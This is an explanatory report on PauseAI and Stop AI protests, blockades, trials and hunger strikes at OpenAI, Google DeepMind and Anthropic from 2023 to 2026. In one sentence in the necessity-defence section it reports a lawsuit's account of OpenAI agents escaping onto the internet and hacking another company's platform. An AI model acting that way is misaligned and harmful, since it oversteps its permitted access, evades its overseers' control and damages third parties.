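# PauseAI and Stop AI protests and hunger strikes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

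## Who are PauseAI and Stop AI, and what did they want from the labs?

PauseAI and Stop AI are activist groups that oppose building AI smarter than people. They protest at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, particularly OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants developers to stop training more capable models until they can show that the models are safe, and it keeps its protests within the law. Stop AI, which two people formerly involved in PauseAI started in 2024, wants a permanent worldwide ban, and its members have broken the law in pursuit of it. Both groups are small, and a typical demonstration in 2024 or 2025 drew a few dozen people.

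### The extinction argument

The labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled definition that roughly means AI able to do everything a human mind can do. Superintelligence is a further step, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Engineers train such systems on data instead of writing out their rules, and researchers poorly understand how they work inside. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, describes the fear that people who cannot explain today's systems may badly misjudge how a stronger one will act, and that if they have by then built it into daily life and weapons, the mistake could end in human extinction.

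Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said in a podcast recorded early in 2024, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, that even if developers gave a machine roughly human values, small mismatches might grow into large ones once its abilities vastly exceeded ours. She did not claim to know whether they would. Anthony Bailey, a PauseAI protester in London, told Gordon he was worried because the systems that people could most easily lose control of are also the ones worth the most money.

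Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of deep learning, have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The third, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought people were exploiting fear of the technology. In an invitation to a protest at OpenAI, Stop AI put Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction at 50%, but a July 2026 news report reposted on Slashdot gives it as 10% to 20%.

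In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. Protesters treat those signatures as an admission that the people building the technology agree it might kill everyone and are building it anyway. In its demands for an international protest that October, PauseAI (2023) accepted that the companies were "locked in a race" and asked signatories of such statements to say openly that they would prefer not to build the technology if that were a viable option.

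Signing meant acknowledging the danger without necessarily agreeing that stopping was the remedy. Michaël Trazzi, the podcast's host, who would fast outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, described how a lab leader might reason. A lab two years ahead of everyone else could use that lead to work on safety before taking the dangerous step, so it should try to get ahead. Elmore replied that nobody knows where the dangerous step is. She argued that stopping just before it would require someone who could identify it, and that anyone who could do so would already have solved much of the problem.

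### A pause or a permanent ban

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, PauseAI's name came from an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is now the group's largest single funder. PauseAI has grown into a network of national groups. The British one, led by the AI safety researcher Joseph Miller, matters most for what follows.

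PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Its founder, Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on animal welfare at a think tank. The two groups share a name and a central demand, but da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the American group has different leaders and a different approach.

Elmore uses "pause" to mean a global, indefinite halt to training models more advanced than the current ones, ideally under a treaty like the one on nuclear non-proliferation. The pause would end if researchers solved the safety problem. She could imagine giving up the campaign if, for example, they learned to predict a model's behavior from its internals. She could also imagine them finding after decades that no method works, in which case she thought people should try not to build the technology at all.

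At the start of 2024, Sam Kirchner headed a group called No AGI, which objected to AGI even if it were perfectly safe. Kirchner argued that an AGI that does everything for everyone would take away people's work, and with it much of what gives their lives meaning. He called this the psychological threat. A convincing demonstration of safety would end PauseAI's campaign, but it would not answer this objection. As an alternative to AGI, Kirchner proposed research on whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software.

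Later in 2024, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI. Reichstadter was a veteran of civil disobedience who had climbed a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest for abortion rights. In July 2025, the group was demanding that the US government shut down OpenAI, close every other company building AGI and permanently ban its development. By that November, it said its aim was a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, and it ended a public statement by vowing never to pause.

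The groups split over whether to break the law. Both founders of Stop AI had been involved in PauseAI, but they wanted to practise civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and nonviolently in protest and accepting arrest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In a November 2025 statement, which circulated with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US said its leaders had refused to let the two men chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstruct people leaving. Stop AI later did much the same, and police arrested three of its members at OpenAI's doors in February 2025. Stop AI says it removed both founders later that year.

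PauseAI US has strict rules for an activist group. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and any security staff on site, and they turn away signs that show blood or that someone might read as a threat. One volunteer keeps the pavement clear. Elmore's reasons in early 2024 were partly tactical. PauseAI was among the first groups in the field, and she wanted its conduct to be beyond reproach. She did not think disruption was always wrong, and said she could see a place for a separate, more extreme organisation that did stunts, as the animal rights group PETA does.

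### Why protest at all

Elmore had followed AI safety for about ten years through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of the field's funding. Its members mostly tried to solve the technical problem themselves or to influence the labs from inside. They assumed that the public would not understand the issue and that politicians would think them crazy. Polls taken around the time of the March 2023 letter showed wide support for regulating AI, which persuaded Elmore otherwise.

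Elmore also thought protest could show outsiders who is on which side. People who hear that AI might kill everyone, and then see those who say so working at the labs or going to parties with lab staff, reasonably wonder whether anyone means it. A crowd outside an office makes the sides clear, which also suits reporters. Her first protest, 25 people at Meta's San Francisco building in 2023, drew far more press interest than her second, which was part of an international day of action about a British government summit on AI safety.

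Elmore also wanted to attach a stigma to working at OpenAI. She knew people there who, she believed, would never have taken their jobs if doing so had carried any stigma. They had excellent pay, interesting work and general admiration, and protesters could at least reduce the admiration. Trazzi doubted this would work. Most of OpenAI's staff had rallied to Altman, their chief executive, when the board dismissed him in November 2023, even under intense public attention, and a few people with placards might only make them angry. Elmore granted that her disapproval would not outweigh what the company offered, but she hoped to dissuade people who were undecided about joining and so make it a little harder for OpenAI to find talent.

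She also rejected the advice to wait for a "warning shot", an AI accident frightening enough to rouse the public. She argued that movements which seem to spring up after a disaster usually have organisers already in place, and that the first AI disaster might be too severe to recover from.

### The protest at OpenAI, 12 February 2024

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI changed its usage policies, the rules for people who use ChatGPT and its other public services. The old text, NBC San Diego reported, had barred activity with a high risk of physical harm, and it named weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. The new text dropped the mention of the military but still forbade using the service to harm people or develop weapons. The following week Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said that the company was working with the US Department of Defense on AI tools, including open-source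 cybersecurity software. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, explained the rewrite as an attempt to make the document clearer and more readable, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Is Tech Giant OpenAI Weakening Firm's Stance Against Business With Militaries?*

Elmore had already planned a general protest at OpenAI for February. The news gave her what campaigners call a small ask, a limited demand that reporters can build a story around, alongside the big ask of a pause. She said on the podcast that OpenAI would refuse small asks anyway and that making them felt "performative". But when a participant suggested demanding that the company undo its involvement with the Pentagon, she adopted the idea.

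On the evening of Monday 12 February, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco as staff left for the day, VentureBeat reported. PauseAI US organised the protest jointly with Kirchner's No AGI. The protesters called on OpenAI to stop developing AGI, end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients, and they pleaded with its engineers to quit their work on advanced AI. Elmore asked for an indefinite global pause "until it's safe". Kirchner said that nobody should be building AGI.

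Elmore's argument that evening relied more on OpenAI's record than on its work for the military. Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but when it tried to that November, he was back within days. Now, she argued, the company had rewritten a usage policy when it became inconvenient. She asked what such rules were for if they never restrained OpenAI, and concluded that only outside regulation would. VentureBeat's report quotes no reply from the company, whose public answer on the policy was still the one Felix had given in January.

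### The dispute over the publicity

The sharpest criticism came from Mikhail Samin, who had attended and shared the protesters' worry about AI. In a public post, Samin charged that the publicity had misled people. Early versions said that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out the company's mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. Samin considered the corrected version misleading too, because it said that OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses and was then taking the Pentagon as a client, but omitted that the work consisted of open-source cybersecurity and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Samin also argued that the old policy had not prevented such work, since it governed the public service and OpenAI could always have signed a separate contract with anyone. Samin reported that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they believed that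 OpenAI might be assisting with weapons, and that a housemate lost interest in coming after learning the details.

Elmore admitted the error about the charter and called it stupid. While drafting the press release weeks earlier, she had begun using one word for both documents and had partly convinced herself that OpenAI had crossed a more serious line than it had. When she discovered the mistake, she corrected the text with a visible note and told the protesters' group chat. She denied any deception. She also rejected Samin's proposal that the effective altruism community create some check on such actions, because PauseAI US did not answer to that community. She later partly conceded the criticism about missing context, writing that she had not expected people to assume the work involved combat and had probably lost sight of how a newcomer would read the announcement.

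On the podcast, Elmore repeatedly says "charter", which fits her account of an honest mix-up. She also says she does not know what OpenAI is doing for the Pentagon. When Trazzi objects that this is a risky basis for a protest, she replies that the company deliberately keeps such things from the public. Another participant then tells her that the work concerns cybersecurity tools and that OpenAI still rules out weapons. Samin had also warned her privately in January about the phrase "taking the Pentagon as a client". Elmore therefore had the missing facts and a warning about the wording before the protest. This makes the publicity careless and misleading, but it does not show that she meant to fool anyone.

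OpenAI's military work grew. By October 2024, Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) described the company as veering into defence contracting. Local News Matters (2026) reported that OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon in early 2026, soon after Anthropic had refused to widen the permitted uses of its own models. On 3 March, protesters returned to OpenAI's headquarters, chanting against a "robot war". The participant who briefed Elmore on the podcast had argued that an unopposed small step would invite a larger one. Later events fit that argument better than they fit the wording of the 2024 announcement.

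### From the Seoul summit to Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI aimed its next large action at governments. On 13 May 2024, a week before an international AI summit in Seoul, its supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany and Australia. Turnout was modest, and in London Gordon found about 20 people outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The protesters wanted governments to freeze the development of new frontier models and let it resume only if companies submitted to thorough safety evaluations. PauseAI organised another international round of protests in February 2025, before a summit in France.

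At the Seoul summit, Google, OpenAI and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which gave the group promises it could hold a lab to. The companies agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to explain what part outsiders, such as government safety institutes, had played in testing. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a safety report. A short model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model, followed 22 days later with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages, which mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

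PauseAI responded with a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025. It called this its biggest yet. About 60 people came, though PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, the sign-up page, had listed 100 as going. The demands, set out in PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), were far narrower than a pause:

- Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
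- It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
- It should say, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers had examined the model, and when.

The group conceded that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that a company that ignores its promises while the risks are low is unlikely to keep them when the stakes are higher. Its ultimate goal remained a moratorium.

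Members of PauseAI UK also emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter to Hassabis signed by 60 parliamentarians from several parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The letter repeated the three demands and accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Miller told TIME that other companies had apparently broken their word too, and that PauseAI UK had picked Google because DeepMind was nearby.

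Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks by the government's UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. In April, a Google executive had explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental". The letter rejected that label, with some reason, since Google had offered the model to all its free users within days. The company gave TIME the names of testers it had previously withheld, including the firm Apollo Research, and confirmed that the government institute had received the model only after its public release. These disclosures partly met the third demand.

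It is unclear whether PauseAI US protested at Anthropic in these two years. WIRED wrote in November 2025 that people affiliated with Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI had demonstrated outside several San Francisco companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but it did not say which group protested at which office. PauseAI's milestones for 2024 and 2025 include protests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because PauseAI US runs its own campaigns. The best-documented action at Anthropic is Reichstadter's hunger strike of September 2025.

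Lawful protest continued in 2026 under new names. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), a nonprofit called Irreplaceable organised a rally of about two dozen people outside OpenAI on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had launched the group that August, and the rally was one of many that day across 50 American cities and campuses.

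## What happened when Stop AI blockaded OpenAI?

Stop AI began its blockades on 12 September 2024, when members blocked the road in front of OpenAI's offices at 1515 Third Street in San Francisco. On 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street. Prosecutors charged the founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, over the three actions. Stop AI advertised their trial, due to begin on 6 January 2025, as a public event. It told supporters that the two men would argue their actions were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

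KQED reported that most of Stop AI's members had once shared a house in West Oakland. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, had moved to the area from Seattle. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami. Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, joined the campaign after presentations on AI convinced her that human extinction was a real possibility in the fairly near future.

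### The chained doors, 22 February 2025

On Saturday 22 February 2025, while the 2024 charges were still pending, Stop AI members returned to OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors, saying that a company that admitted its product could kill everyone should not exist. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat, then ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. He and several others sat down in front of the door. OpenAI's offices were closed that day, so the blockade probably kept few people, if any, from working.

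OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*. Officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. Police cut the chain and detained several people, including Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. By late 2025 Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner were co-defendants awaiting trial for trespassing and other misdemeanours.

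### The plan to plead necessity

All three admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business. They told KQED that they were going to trial to draw attention to their cause, not to prove their innocence. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time in history that a jury "of normal people" considered the threat of extinction from AI. The threat would come before the jury through the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm.

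California's standard jury instruction on necessity puts the burden on the defendant, who must show that each of these things is more likely true than not:

- The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.
- There was no adequate legal alternative.
- The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
- The defendant believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm, and a reasonable person would have believed it too.
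- The defendant had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

A judge can also keep the defence from the jury altogether if the evidence for it is too thin.

Stop AI had the most to say about the size of the harm and whether its fear was reasonable. Geoffrey Hinton shared that fear, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had shared it at times. Kaufmyn cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". If jurors took such statements seriously, padlocking a door would seem a minor harm compared with the one the protesters feared.

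An emergency is much harder to show, because a necessity defence normally concerns a harm that is about to happen. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years", and a person who may have three years can try many lawful options first. Reichstadter compared humanity to people being pushed towards a cliff, and said that nobody knew how close the edge was. That is a sensible reason for stopping early, but it doesn't show that the harm is about to happen.

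There were lawful alternatives. PauseAI was marching and writing to legislators, and the police had offered the protesters a spot on the pavement a few feet away. Civil litigation was also possible. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco's Superior Court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction against the companies. It begins with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped onto the internet and hacked another company's platform, so nobody could have brought that exact case in February 2025.

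In mid-2026, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning its attention from AI executives to the politicians in City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". If so, Stop AI could have lobbied them in 2025 instead of blockading OpenAI. That makes it harder to defend the blockade on the grounds that the law requires an *adequate* alternative and lawful campaigning had not slowed the labs at all.

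The necessity defence is weakest on whether the blockade could have prevented any harm. The office was already closed, and the blockade ended when the police cut the chain. Even a longer blockade would have left every other lab at work. Reichstadter answered that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and had led to a demand for Altman's testimony. In his theory of change, the protest leads to a trial, the trial informs the public, and the public forces governments to act. That may be plausible, but it depends on persuading a great many other people, as any political campaign does, and a necessity defence needs a more direct link between the crime and the harm it averts.

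Some people around Stop AI hoped for more than publicity. They thought that an acquittal might give the group legal freedom to go on blocking OpenAI's entrances for as long as the company kept causing harm. A former appellate law clerk, in an online exchange with someone speaking for the group, explained why it probably would not:

- Police and prosecutors often find it easier to detain peaceful protesters and let them go than to take them to trial, so the group might never get its jury.
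- An acquittal in a trial court does not generally bind other courts. The prosecution cannot appeal it, so a higher court would probably rule on the question only if the protesters first lost.
- Even a binding ruling that blockades were not criminal would not necessarily stop the police or OpenAI from physically removing people, and the company could still sue for damages.

The clerk acknowledged that an acquittal might have some informal influence, by discouraging prosecutors from bringing similar cases or giving another judge an argument to follow.

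The group's advocate conceded much of this. He had already doubted that a verdict would let the protesters off every time, but he had not considered a civil suit. He thought one might be a useful chance to make the case against OpenAI publicly, and noted that Kirchner had no money to lose. He accepted removal by the police as part of the process. In response to the first objection, he predicted that the authorities would eventually bring charges if the blockades continued, and that blockading would become easier if they did not. The authorities did bring charges. He also believed that the protesters at the gates were sitting on the public pavement, though those at the chained doors in February 2025 were not.

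### Altman's subpoena and the stay-away order

In November 2025, a member of the defence team walked up to Altman on stage at San Francisco's Sydney Goldstein Theater, where he was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served him with a subpoena to testify. The defendants wanted to question him under oath about his statements on the danger of AI. The incident made national news, which the blockades had seldom done.

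Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge, and in December the court quashed it, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn said her side hoped to reissue it. She thought Altman's testimony would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed a necessity defence, because it would bear on whether the danger was real. Neither OpenAI nor Altman publicly addressed that argument. OpenAI did not answer KQED's questions, and Altman's lawyer declined to comment.

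After an earlier arrest, a judge had ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises. On 3 December he announced on X that he would continue his protest there. Police arrested him outside the headquarters the next day for allegedly violating the order, and the county jail was still holding him without bond on 5 December. The trial had been due to start that day, but the court had moved it to 29 January 2026.

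### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

By then the group had lost its other founder, Kirchner. He did not appear at the hearing on 21 November 2025, and Judge Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. The same day, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that the authorities believed he had made. Police warned that he might be violent.

On 22 November Stop AI said publicly that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member. It said that his statements and the attack had made members afraid he might get a weapon and use it against employees of companies pursuing superintelligence. The group added that it still cared about him. Fortune reported that he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall during an internal dispute. Hall was Stop AI's interim leader at the time, according to *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025). Kirchner posted that he was no longer associated with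 the group.

The missed hearing, the warrant and the lockdown are established. Stop AI alleges that the assault happened, and the authorities believe Kirchner was behind the threats. Stop AI deserves some credit for warning the public about its own founder, since doing so obviously hurt its reputation as a nonviolent group.

Kirchner, who was 27, then vanished. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him by the time Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026. At a press conference that morning, she asked him on the livestream to get in touch, saying that the group was worried about him and that everyone could learn from past mistakes.

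### Wynd Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco, so the trial that the group had advertised for January 2025 cannot have taken place as planned. About 20 supporters, most of them in red, gathered on the steps of City Hall before her first appearance. They included Reichstadter and David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable and who urged people to take direct, nonviolent action. The defendants had meant to use the case for publicity, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn blamed short notice, since the court had told her only the previous Thursday to appear.

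On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of all four misdemeanours:

- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot

The last of these is the legal name of the offence, and nothing suggests that anyone at the sit-in was violent. Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the first charge because of concerns about the First Amendment, which protects free speech. If that is right, three convictions stand, though Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary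 Threatening Humanity* still listed interference with a business among the convictions in August.

The jurors probably got to weigh the necessity defence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known academics to warn about AI, testified as an expert witness. An AI expert would probably have had little to add to a dispute about a chain and a padlock unless the judge had allowed some evidence about the danger of AI. ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli news report, says that the jury was not convinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law. Neither fact establishes whether Begert formally instructed the jurors on the defence, because a judge can admit evidence about a danger and then decide that it falls short of what the defence requires.

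The jury in Kaufmyn's case heard from Russell, an expert on AI risk. That April, a federal judge in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI had barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe in his testimony, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported. Altman seems never to have testified in Kaufmyn's case. Kaufmyn mentioned Russell's evidence when she said how much the verdict had surprised her. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said.

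Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She received 14 days, fines and fees that she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. She expected Kaufmyn to serve only seven days, because each day in a California jail earns two days of credit. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) also gives about a week but attributes the reduction to time already served. Mishaan's explanation is more reliable, and ynet also attributes the reduction to California's rules for counting days in custody.

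Kaufmyn's term was due to start on 14 August. Several outlets described her as the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. That can be true only if it means jailed after a conviction, because the same county jail had held Reichstadter eight months earlier. Kaufmyn told Democracy Now! from jail that AI might eventually kill everyone, but she spent more of her short statement on harms she already saw, including surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and Israel's use of AI in Gaza. This was a broader argument than the one she had needed in court, which depended on a single emergency.

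It is unclear what became of the charges against Reichstadter and Kirchner. Coverage of Kaufmyn's trial and conviction mentions neither a verdict nor a dismissal for Reichstadter. Kirchner could not stand trial while he was missing.

### The blockade of Anthropic, 19 November 2026

Sit-ins continued after Kaufmyn's conviction. On 10 August, days before she was due in jail, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Stop AI itself had begun demonstrating at San Francisco's City Hall, where Kaufmyn hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, an old acquaintance and president of the city's board of supervisors. But three months later, its members were blocking a lab's doors again.

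Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. That day, more than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters on Howard Street, several times the turnout at Kaufmyn's press conferences, and there was another protest in New York. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) noted that Anthropic itself had told investors, in its filing for the sale, that poorly safeguarded AI might escape human control and "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

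Many in the crowd wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design or train their own, more capable successors. This demand was narrower than Stop AI's call for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and people with a range of views could support it. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) describes worries ranging from a financial bubble to labs doing their research with models they cannot control. Krueger spoke, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", also took part. Anthropic said on its website that RSI was not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

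By 2:30 p.m., when most of the crowd had gone home, police had handcuffed four demonstrators, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors to the lobby. Officers then formed a wall in front of the entrance while Stop AI members kept walking around the building with their signs. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would each get a ticket and a court date and then be released.

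## What did the September 2025 hunger strikes ask for, and how did the labs answer?

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco. On a chalkboard he had written "Hunger Strike Day 1" and a demand that Anthropic stop the race to general intelligence. He was 45, and *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) describes him as the former owner of a jewellery business in Florida. He still faced charges for blockading OpenAI. According to Morgan (2026), he had left Stop AI in August amid internal disputes, so he came to Anthropic as an individual. In April 2022 he had held a two-week hunger strike outside the Miami-Dade County mayor's office to demand that she declare a climate emergency.

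Anthropic was not an obvious target, since it says it emphasises safety research alongside its products. Former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021. Reichstadter objected that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had acknowledged the risk of extinction and was building the technology anyway. Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, adds that Anthropic had just raised $13 billion and that one of its founders, Benjamin Mann, had predicted AGI as early as 2027 or 2028. Reichstadter thought a company truly frightened of AGI would not be expanding like this.

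Around 5 September, Michaël Trazzi began a fast outside Google DeepMind's offices in Pancras Square, London. He was 29, had worked in AI safety research, and was the podcast host who had questioned Elmore about protest the year before. Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. Reichstadter said nobody had coordinated the London fasts with him beforehand, and Trazzi said he would probably not have been there without Reichstadter's example.

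Trazzi stopped first. On Thursday 11 September he announced on X that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to end the fast, according to SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Reports conflict about the date, but his own post is the best evidence, and by that date he had fasted for about six days. Sheremet, who had said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted, fasted for 16 days.

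Reichstadter continued his strike for 30 days, until about the end of September. Press counts can differ by a day. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* counts 9 September as his eighth day, but it was the ninth by the count on his own chalkboard. By then he was sitting hunched in a wheeled walking frame. When he stopped, he wrote that "corrupt and inept governments" were protecting the companies.

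Going without food for this long can permanently damage the heart and other organs, and it can kill. During his fast, Trazzi wrote that he thought the strikes were relatively safe given how short they had been so far, but he fainted within days.

### What the strikers demanded

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals did. On the first day he gave the security guard in the lobby a letter for Amodei. He described its contents in *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025): he had asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to end the race, and had told him he would be outside waiting for an answer. He later gave SF Standard three demands:

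- Anthropic should stop endangering lives by developing AI.
- It should use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations.
- Amodei should explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives.

Reichstadter did not object to all AI. He thought people could do great things with "very limited systems" that carried less risk.

Meeting the first demand would have wrecked Anthropic's business, but Reichstadter also offered a much easier way to end the strike. He told SF Standard that he would carry on until Amodei agreed to meet him. He told Wilkins that if Amodei would not stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face".

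Trazzi and Sheremet made a different request. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major AI company agreed to stop too. Sheremet asked for the same thing.

DeepMind would have given up far less by making this conditional pause pledge than Anthropic would have by meeting Reichstadter's demand. A lab that stops alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that keep going, and one of those rivals may build superintelligence anyway. Under the pledge, DeepMind could have kept working until every other major lab had agreed to stop.

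The pledge Trazzi asked for is also harder to refuse. A lab leader can tell Reichstadter that stopping alone would achieve nothing because the others would carry on, but that doesn't answer Trazzi's request. To refuse it, Hassabis would have had to say that he would keep going even if everyone else stopped, or that no such agreement could work. Trazzi thought the pledge was reasonable to expect from Hassabis, given Hassabis's public statements about AI safety.

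The SF Standard wrote that Reichstadter, too, asked for a halt only if other companies paused, but neither his own account of the letter nor his three demands include that condition.

Trazzi's one sentence left most of the terms open, including what counts as a major AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly qualify, but Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers are less clear cases. If the list is long, any company on it can prevent the pledge from ever taking effect, but if it is short, DeepMind might have to stop while companies left off the list caught up, which is the risk the condition was supposed to remove.

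He also did not say who would check that labs complied. Companies train models inside their own data centres, where outsiders cannot easily see what the chips are doing. A lab that suspected a rival of cheating would have a reason to resume training and no independent body to settle the question. Google and PauseAI had just spent the summer arguing over whether a model Google called experimental counted as released, even though the promises in that dispute were more detailed than this one.

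*I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025) summarizes Trazzi's demand as a call for Hassabis to halt new model releases, but Trazzi's own statement refers to development. The difference matters because a company that stopped only its releases could go on training stronger models and using them internally. People who fear losing control of an AI system have reason to worry about it even before it is released.

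It is also unclear how the pledge would take effect. If every lab promises to stop once all the others have agreed to stop, each may wait for the rest. The pledges work only if a conditional promise counts as agreement, so that they all take effect when the last lab signs. Critics of the hunger strikes objected that the labs would never all agree unless governments made them.

### Appeals to employees

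The strikers addressed the labs' staff as well as their chief executives. Two days into his fast, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and repair the harm already done. Trazzi called on DeepMind's staff to do everything in their power to stop the race, which could mean speaking up inside the company, refusing certain work or resigning. On a video call with Sheremet, Reichstadter said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," after telling the story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there.

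Elmore had given blunter advice in 2024, saying that people who care about AI safety should not work for the companies building AGI at all. She told The Inside View that she remembered when people in the field still debated whether such jobs were acceptable. Those in favour argued that a lab ought to have a safety team and that its members could influence the company. Elmore thought the labs had instead influenced them, and had "captured the people who cared about" safety. It seemed very convenient to her that these people now believed safety work meant developing a more capable model and then testing it, since that requires building the model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

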